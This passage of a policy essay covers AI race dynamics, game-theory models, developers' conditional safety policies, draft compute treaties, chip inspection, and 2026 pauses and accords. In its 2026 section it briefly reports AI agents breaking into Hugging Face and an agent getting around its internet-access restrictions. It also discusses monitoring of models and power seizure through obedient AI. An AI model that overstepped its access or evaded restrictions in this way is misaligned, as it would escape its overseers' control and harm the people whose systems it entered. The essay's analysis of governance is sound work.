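### A race in which everyone cuts corners

In the stopping model, only the careful project makes a choice, whereas in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) every developer does.

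Their model has n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 10, skipping every precaution gains a team little compared with the usual differences in capability. If μ is 0.1, it is nearly enough to win.

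Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors begin with teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. They thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. Suppose every team has chosen the same s, and one considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. No team wants to change its safety level once the gain and the cost are equal:

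s = μ/(en), for μ below en.

If μ is en or higher, every team chooses complete safety.

With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, s falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Because s depends on enmity and the number of teams n only through their product, doubling either one increases the danger by the same amount.

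Knowing their own or their rivals' capabilities can lead teams to take more risks. A team that discovers it is weak can compensate by cutting corners on safety, and a leader that sees a close rival has to do the same to stay ahead. The table gives the chance of disaster at μ = 1 for three levels of knowledge.

| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
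|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 (extension) | 2 | 75% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 (extension) | 5 | 90% | 91% | 83% |

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through trust, shared technology and mergers, and directing research towards methods where taking risks brings little advantage. They admit that keeping capabilities secret, which their result sometimes favours, makes trust harder to build.

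### When a rival's success is worse than disaster

The careful project in this scenario may think the director's success would be worse than extinction, which would give it an enmity above 1. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams like this but treat them as beyond the scope of their paper, so the last two rows of the table are an extension of their model, not a result of theirs.

The formula for teams that know nothing still holds when enmity, e, is above 1, because its derivation doesn't require e to be 1 or less. An enmity of 2 corresponds to v = −1 in the stopping model, provided the rival's system works. This enmity raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 75% with two teams, and from 80% to 90% with five.

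In the original model, when every team knows every team's capability, a leader whose capability exceeds the next team's by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/e, just low enough that the second team doesn't think overtaking is worth the risk. In the extension, when e is above 1, the second team would take any risk to overtake, but it can't take fewer than zero precautions, so the leader can choose a safety level of Δ and still win. The danger therefore stops rising once e reaches 1, and full knowledge becomes safer than ignorance when e is above 1 + 1/n (for μ up to 1). So a careful project that dreads its rival has more reason to find out exactly how far ahead it is, at least if the rival can't speed up further by other means.

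At this level of enmity (e = 2), a completely safe race between two equally matched teams gives each team an equal chance of a payoff of 1 or −1. The average payoff is zero, the same as for a disaster. At any higher enmity, each team would prefer a certain disaster to this race. The model leaves out the option both teams might like best, which is that nobody builds the system.

It also gives every team the same enmity, which doesn't fit the scenario well. The careful project may regard the director's success as worse than extinction, while the director may regard the project's success as only a disappointment. If he believes a disaster is possible, he has less reason than the project to risk one.

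### What later models change

Later work reaches conflicting conclusions about when making capabilities public lowers the risk. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), by Emery-Xu and colleagues, found that it does, except in a highly rivalrous race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. In the extension above, strong rivalry makes public knowledge helpful. These results depend so heavily on the details of the model that none of them is a good basis for deciding what to keep secret.

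The teams in Armstrong's model choose once and can't respond to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and both firms are at risk whenever the more advanced one is ahead of that research. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high, racing without limit is no longer stable, but there is a stable arrangement in which the firms keep pace with safety research. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen, and the firms may be stuck racing although both would prefer to slow down. In one example, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing.

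In the same model, secrecy makes restraint harder because the longer a firm can develop a new system before its rival sees it, the larger the lead it gains by cheating. At intermediate levels of danger, slowing down together may work only if rivals see new systems soon enough. This differs from the 2013 result because a firm in this model can respond when it sees a rival racing, and expecting that response gives the rival a reason not to start.

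In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can stop permanently but may not trust each other. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the race can't continue beyond a certain point. If they find out slowly enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. They also consider a firm that suspects its rival is "crazy", meaning it will never stop. With little enough trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are in fact rational. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first.

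The firms in both models want to make money, and a disaster ends their profits. A firm that has fallen far behind still earns something, so its rival's success is never as bad for it as a disaster, and their enmity is always below 1. The "crazy" rival is the closest thing in these models to the director, or to a cult that wants everyone dead.

The analysis in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, concerns two states that either race or pause. If a state that is racing wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C, where C can be much larger than 1. There are four possible situations:

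- Both states pause because a catastrophe would be so bad.
- Both race.
- Each pauses if it trusts the other to pause.
- The leader pauses and the weaker state races to overtake it.

The last of these is close to the scenario considered here. For two equally strong states in a winner-takes-all race, with low uncertainty about the technology, Roussel and colleagues' formulas make a joint pause stable once C is above about 1.6. Above about 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races. On the earlier scale, where enmity is W/(1 + C), these thresholds are about 0.39 and 0.10. A state that thinks a catastrophe would be far worse than losing has low enmity, so it is willing to pause.

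Roussel and colleagues don't put an enmity of 2 into the same formulas, but doing so gives a much less hopeful result. A leader facing a rival that races would pause only if it had about a 97% chance of winning when both behaved alike. So these models give reason to hope that self-interest will lead to restraint, but mainly when rivals fear a disaster more than they fear each other.

### Arguments for and against racing

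In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the case for racing before arguing against it. The case assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it can dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who controls it, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. Its supporters add that good uses of AGI would bring enormous benefits, and that it is better to have them sooner. Safety researchers may also need advanced systems to study and to help with their work, so slowing down might not help them much.

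Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing isn't even in the winner's interest. Several of the dangers would remain even if every system did exactly what its operator wanted. For example, a country that expects a rival to gain complete dominance has a reason to attack first. AI might also find submarines and missiles that are now safe from a first strike. Even a false belief that it could might lead nuclear powers to keep their weapons ready to launch immediately. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

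A race would also weaken the safety research meant to make it survivable. Much of that research tests whether a system is dangerous, which is of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping if it is. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems before the next arrives, and governments can't speed up laws and international agreements to match.

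Winning the race may also be worth less than it seems. A project whose AI is fifteen generations ahead might be able to dominate its rivals, but a lead of one generation might not be enough. Rivals who are falling behind can steal the system or sabotage the project.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind racing to build superintelligence defeat the case for it. If superintelligence would overpower any army, rivals have a strong reason to attack the project before it is finished. Losing control of such a system would be as dangerous to its owner as to anyone else. The few people who controlled it could overpower their own country, so the United States might lose its democracy even if it won a race meant to protect it. The conclusion holds whether or not rivals can steal the research, because the lead disappears if they can and they are more likely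 to use force if they can't.

The two papers describe the choice with these payoffs for one side. The numbers are only meant to show which outcomes it prefers.

| | Both hold back | Only this side races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, counting the dangers | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The same, also doubting that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
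| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With the payoffs in the third row, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. These payoffs alone don't justify restraint, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also rely on the further benefits of cooperation. If those benefits raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, holding back would be better whenever the rival was more likely than not to hold back too. In Katzke and Futerman's version, which they call a trust dilemma, an 11% chance that the rival will hold back is enough to make holding back the better choice.

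But the director wouldn't accept the fourth row. He prefers racing alone to everything else, because he thinks he can steer his system and wants to rule. The trust dilemma describes two governments that each fear war or losing control. Katzke and Futerman also give an example of how such a government might still race. It sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that its rival will build one if it doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. If it thinks the rival's success would be twice as bad, the same reasoning would justify a risk of up to 40%.

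People don't have to rank the outcomes this way. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. His enmity was below 1 even though the rival was about as bad as anyone could name.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race no matter what. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. Their argument is persuasive when the rival is mostly reacting. In the stopping model with v = −1, suppose 0.15 of the rival's launch rate of 0.2 is a response to the careful project's own hurry. By visibly slowing down, the project lowers the rate to 0.05 and can wait 3.4 years instead of 1.1.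 If the whole 0.2 comes from the director's wish to rule, slowing down does not lower the rate, and the project has to find some other way to stop or delay him.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Two leading developers have safety policies that take rivals' actions into account. One is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards the company requires for dangerous capabilities. Under a revision made in April 2025, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

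Anthropic had promised to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

There is a reasonable case for such policies. A developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one, and if it promises to stop but would break that promise under pressure, it misleads everyone who relies on it. The heads of the leading companies say they would prefer to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, when asked in January 2026, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

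But these conditions release a developer from its promises when the race is closest, which is when Armstrong's model predicts the most corner-cutting. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival requires little if the rival has no safeguards. Two developers with similar clauses could also take turns lowering their standards, each citing the other's last release, although OpenAI's other conditions would slow this. Anthropic judges for itself whether its lead is significant, and at that point it has a strong commercial reason to decide that it isn't.

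A conditional policy can also encourage restraint. Katzke and Futerman point out that in a trust dilemma, a credible promise to hold back if the other side does may be enough to persuade the other side to hold back. But that requires a commitment to stop under stated conditions, and rivals must be able to check it. A clause that only lists the conditions for relaxing safeguards doesn't give them that assurance.

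OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack without waiting for its competitors, and Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules. In September Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools needed to do this. A short pause to fix a known fault sets a developer back much less than the years of waiting the careful project expects to need, so OpenAI's example is weak evidence that anyone would hold back that long while a rival caught up.

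## What agreements between developers and states would have to achieve

A company that pauses alone protects people only from its own system. The careful project also needs something that holds the other actor back while it looks for a safe objective. Each premise of the argument gives an agreement between developers or governments a test to pass:

1. It has to bind the least careful capable party, because one bad launch is enough.
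2. It has to cover actors who arrive later with less computing power, because they will eventually have a comparable system too.
3. It has to detect violations before a launch, because nobody may be able to stop or undo one afterwards.
4. It has to last until somebody has found a safe objective, because the danger lasts that long.

An agreement can include nearly every developer and still achieve very little. Suppose nine developers each have a 0.5% chance per year of launching a system with a disastrous goal, and a tenth has a 20% chance. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them launches such a system in a given year is 23.5%. An agreement that completely restrains the nine lowers this to 20%, while one that completely restrains only the tenth lowers it to 4.4%.

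### Stepping aside and merging

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. It was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

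It isn't clear that OpenAI still feels bound by this. The charter was on its website in June 2026, but the new statement of principles it published in April doesn't mention stepping aside, as Desmarais (2026) points out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. OpenAI now expects to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That could involve more parties than the old promise, but no specific condition would trigger it.

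Even if OpenAI kept its old promise, it would bind only OpenAI, which would also judge whether the other project's values were good enough. Two developers could make the same promise and keep competing, each convinced that it was the safety-conscious one. An actor directing a powerful AI at harmful goals could ignore the promise.

A full merger is easier to check than a promise to stop, because a developer that has handed over its chips and staff can't secretly carry on. It also leaves fewer teams in the race. In the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, with enmity and μ both at 1 and nobody knowing any team's capability, the chance of disaster is 80% with five teams. If all but the director merge, two teams remain and the chance falls to 50%. This probably understates the benefit, since the merged team would have more computing power and so a longer lead.

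But a merged project lets a thief steal everything from one place. If an ambitious person takes it over, no comparable developer is left to oppose him. A merger between American and Chinese projects also looks very unlikely. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, President Trump said in September 2026 that he "would rather not integrate" because the United States was at least a year ahead.

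### Draft treaties

A treaty could limit everyone's training instead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped dangerous advances in AI but let people keep using current, safe applications. The draft starts from the premise, stated in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), that a superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely cause a catastrophe, whoever built it.

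The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, and would allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 only under monitoring. Owners of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to register it and accept monitoring.

A fixed limit on computation weakens as methods improve. Suppose a dangerous system would take 10^27 operations with today's methods, a thousand times the limit. If better methods cut the requirement tenfold each year, a developer could legally build the system after three years, which gives the careful project in the story just enough time. If the project needed ten years, methods could improve no more than about twofold a year for the limit to hold that long.

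Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban matters as much as the limit on training, because if methods improve twofold a year instead of tenfold, the same limit lasts ten years instead of three. Governments could also keep lowering the limit, but each time they would have to stop more groups, and smaller ones, from doing things that had been legal the year before.

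The conditions for ending the treaty are just as important. Scher and colleagues would keep the halt until development can proceed without extinction, geopolitical instability or misuse by malicious actors. Another draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also identifies uncontrolled systems and human misuse as dangers. It would allow human-level AI only once the international community is confident that people can control it and that the necessary national and international governance is in place.

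A treaty would have to stay in force after developers learned to control their systems, because a director with harmful goals would then have a system he trusted, while the careful project might still have no safe objective. *The Hopium Wars* comes close to treating control as sufficient, because the national safety standards it recommends would keep AGI off the market mainly for lack of control. Regulators applying those standards would also have to ask who controlled the system and for what purpose, or the director's system might pass.

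### What inspectors can observe

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to watch. Only a few companies make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. A hundred thousand H100s with their cooling need roughly 140 megawatts, which requires large power lines and buildings that satellites can see. A thousand H100s would be harder to spot because they need only about as much power as a large office building.

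Random checks can reveal whether registered chips are where they should be. If an owner has secretly moved a share d of them, and inspectors look for n chips chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − (1 − d)^n.

If 1% of registered chips are missing, inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95% chance of noticing. The chance falls to 26% if only 0.1% are missing. Sampling the registry can't detect chips that were never registered, so inspectors would also have to compare the registry with manufacturers' sales records, including sales from before the agreement.

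The more chips are hidden, the sooner inspectors have to notice. The table assumes that an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, and that a dangerous system takes 10^27 operations with today's methods.

| Hidden H100s | Time to exceed the 10^24 limit | Time to train the dangerous system | The same, once methods are a hundred times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years | 50 years |
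| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9.5 months | 3 days |

A very low limit therefore gives inspectors time. Somebody with 10,000 hidden chips exceeds it within days but needs another eight years to train the dangerous system, so even a yearly search might be enough. Once methods are a hundred times more efficient, the same person needs only a month. A hundredfold improvement takes two years if methods improve tenfold annually and about four if they improve threefold.

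Inspectors who can see the chips still need to find out what they are doing. They can measure power use and the traffic between chips, and they can ask a developer to record its work and then repeat random parts of it to check the record. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because the model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when it serves customers. To distinguish training from customer use, inspectors may need access to code and data that the developer wants to keep secret. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak such information, which a rival government might want.

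Some activities leave almost nothing to observe. Three researchers with a whiteboard can find a better training method, and a copy of a model's weights fits on a portable drive. A data centre looks the same from outside whether the careful project or the director is using it, even if their targets are very different.

Limits on training also don't restrict a system that has already been trained. If the director has one before the treaty begins, inspectors have to control how he runs it. They would have to see the instructions he gives it, which satellites can't observe, so they would need to work inside his organisation.

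Governments have taken some steps towards tracking chips, though mainly to keep them from China. Amodei supports three American bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. One, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have a way of confirming their location. This would help inspectors find smuggled chips, but it wouldn't show what lawful owners were doing with theirs. Export controls may also make a later treaty harder to verify, because they give China a reason to make its own chips, for which foreign inspectors would have no sales records.

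### What companies and governments tried in 2026

Nobody adopted anything like these treaties in 2026, but companies and governments took several smaller steps. In July, computer scientists signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which asked the US government to help prepare for a joint slowdown but did not bind any developer.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. That pause lasted two weeks in August, and the company held back its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, after an agent got around its restrictions on internet access. Each company was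 responding to its own failures, and none of the pauses depended on a rival stopping too. This made them quick to arrange, but it also meant that they restrained nobody else.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a plan for companies and governments to slow AI progress together. Outside evaluators would work permanently inside each leading company, with access like an employee's, to check its training and its safety commitments. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

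Under the plan, Amodei says, companies would continue to train models rather than pause, but would take enough time to make each one safe. He thinks even one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The careful project in the story needs three years, so it would still not have enough time.

Sam Altman, one of the chief executives who backed the plan, also promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Elon Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would make ordinary misuse harder, but an actor who directs his own AI at harmful goals doesn't need to release it to anyone.

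Governments were much less enthusiastic. Trump refused to slow down, and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. The suspicion has some basis. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei doesn't want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States and its allies, and that he supports restricting China's access to advanced chips. To join on those terms, the Chinese government would have to accept staying behind the United States in AI.

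In the United States, companies that agree to slow down also risk breaking competition law. In October 2026 the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* that plaintiffs had already sued over developers' alleged coordination to "pace" AI. Government approval could reduce this risk, but the government has preferred voluntary rules.

Some developers weren't told those rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes talks in August between the White House and leading companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Smaller laboratories complained that they couldn't see the resulting rulebook. A developer can't follow rules it hasn't seen, and the careless actor may well be a small laboratory that wasn't invited to the talks.

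On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, with no new legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor would examine the monitoring and the internal checks, and a board committee would oversee the whole process.

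Such monitoring might detect systems that break into computers on their own, as OpenAI's agents did. It is less suited to detecting an executive who uses an obedient system to seize power, since he may have chosen the internal team and the auditor. The accord provides no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It also sets no limit on how fast anyone may proceed.

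The United States and China reached a narrower understanding at a summit the same month. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese government's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), was nearly identical but kept the term "AI".

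In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China were still setting up the channel. According to the news agency Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), he said each country would use it to tell the other quickly about serious incidents involving its own models. They would also share their experience of testing new models before deployment. The channel could prevent a war if one side's system attacked the other's computers by accident. But it relies on each government to report its own incidents, and a ruler who had deliberately directed an AI to attack the other country wouldn't report it.

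Later that month Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement. Human control reduces the risk that a machine starts a war by mistake, but it does not stop a person from deliberately directing an AI at harmful goals.

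Each of these steps leaves somebody out:

| Step | Who takes part | Who remains free to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | OpenAI and Anthropic, each for its own systems | Every other developer |
| Evaluators inside companies | Anthropic and OpenAI | Any developer that refuses to admit them |
| White House accord | Six American companies | Chinese developers, most smaller ones, and anyone building on open weights |
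| US–China incident channel | Two governments | Other governments, and private groups that neither government knows about |
| Understanding on military AI | The American and Chinese leaders | Other armed forces, and anyone planning a coup with a human in charge |

By the end of the year there was some movement towards binding rules, at least in the United States. Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which, according to Crowell & Moring, includes many of the accord's principles. In October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who have 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. In November Amodei proposed, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), laws that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. They would also limit how fast AI systems could improve their successors.

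A law would bind even American developers that had made no voluntary commitments, which is real progress on the first test. The evaluators could help with the third, because someone with an employee's access might notice that a company was training its systems to be loyal to one person. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with them. But in December, thezvi wrote that companies weren't giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A company hiding that kind of training could also cite trade secrets to limit evaluators' access.

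### Objections to binding agreements

The most common objection is that agreements restrain only people who were already careful. This is largely true of the steps taken in 2026, since a reckless developer could have declined every one of them. But a treaty based on chips doesn't need everyone's consent. If the countries that design and manufacture advanced chips stop selling them to unregistered buyers, the restriction applies to a cult or a small company whether or not it signed anything.

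States are harder to restrain. According to *The Hopium Wars*, if the United States and China each adopted strict standards for their own sakes, they would have a reason to jointly pressure other countries, so that companies couldn't escape to places with weaker governments. Abecassis compares MIRI's proposed coalition to defensive military alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat. A government frightened enough to give up advanced AI at home would presumably take some risks to stop it elsewhere. But a nuclear-armed state could refuse to join, bury its data centres and threaten anyone who attacked them.

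The power needed to enforce such a treaty is dangerous too. Its inspectors would know where every large group of chips was, and its officials would decide which research people could do. Scher and colleagues concede that this carries a risk of authoritarianism. The risk depends partly on whether the treaty lets the enforcers have powerful AI systems. If it exempts one official laboratory to look for a safe objective, whoever controls that laboratory has a monopoly on the most capable systems, and that person may turn out to be someone like the director. Exempting nobody would leave the enforcers with no such system to abuse, but the search for a safe objective would have to proceed without one.

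Joint control by governments that distrust each other would offer some protection. American and Chinese inspectors would watch each other as well as everyone else, and a laboratory that needed both governments' permission to run its system would be harder for either leader to misuse. However, needing both permissions could prevent the laboratory from acting in an emergency.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a similar worry about companies. He agrees with Amodei that the commercial race makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if Amodei's concern is sincere, a slowdown designed by the leading companies may well protect their lead. This is a good reason to have someone else write and enforce the rules, though slowing down could still be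 right.

The remaining objection is that delay lets weaker actors catch up. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. thezvi replies that this seems to concern a pause by the United States or Anthropic alone, and wants Amodei to say whether he would accept an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. An American pause wouldn't give China the lead if China had to stop too.

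Such a pause could still leave more rivals close to the leader when it ended, with better methods and perhaps large stocks of unused chips. But the time gained can outweigh these risks. In the stopping model with v = −1, suppose a three-year agreement cuts the rival's launch rate from 0.2 to 0.05, and the rate jumps to 0.4 when the agreement ends. If the project continues its safety research throughout and launches at the end, its expected value is 0.53, compared with 0.14 without the agreement. That advantage disappears if the agreement also stops the safety research, so a treaty that restricts research has to distinguish safety research from the research it is meant to stop.

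### Why a shared fear of extinction may not be enough

A ban on superintelligence could be easier to keep than an ordinary arms control agreement, where each side wants more weapons than the other and so is always tempted to cheat. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that countries can ban superintelligence for now without agreeing about values, or even about whether anyone should ever build it, as long as they agree that they don't want everyone to die.

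How strong this shared interest is depends on how likely each government thinks it is to lose control. Suppose a government values successful cheating at G and the loss of everyone's lives at −L, with keeping the agreement worth 0, and let q be the chance that it loses control of the system. If it doesn't expect anyone to catch it, cheating looks worthwhile when

(1 − q)G > qL, or q < G/(G + L).

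With G = 1 and L = 9, the government cheats only if it thinks q is below 10%. If it believes the warnings and puts q at 80%, it has no reason to cheat. Its rivals know this, so they can tolerate some gaps in the inspections.

The director can agree with every number except q. If he is confident in his engineers and puts q at 2%, cheating looks worthwhile to him. Better steering methods would make such confidence more reasonable, both for him and for every other government. The shared fear that sustains the ban would therefore weaken as steering improved, possibly before anyone had found a safe objective.

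For a cult that wants everyone dead, L is negative, because losing control of the system would achieve the cult's aim just as success would. Cheating is therefore worthwhile whatever q is. A fanatic who expects his god to reward him for the catastrophe may reason the same way. Neither has any reason to keep an agreement meant to prevent the catastrophe.

An agreement can restrain these people only by denying them the means to carry out their goals. The governments that do fear extinction could withhold chips from them, guard existing models against theft and watch for unregistered data centres. This plan is realistic against a cult as long as dangerous systems need large amounts of computing power. It is much weaker against a ruler whose state has its own chip factories. His government might sign the treaty and help run the inspections, and if inspectors discovered what he was doing, the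 other governments might have to rely on the threat of sabotage.
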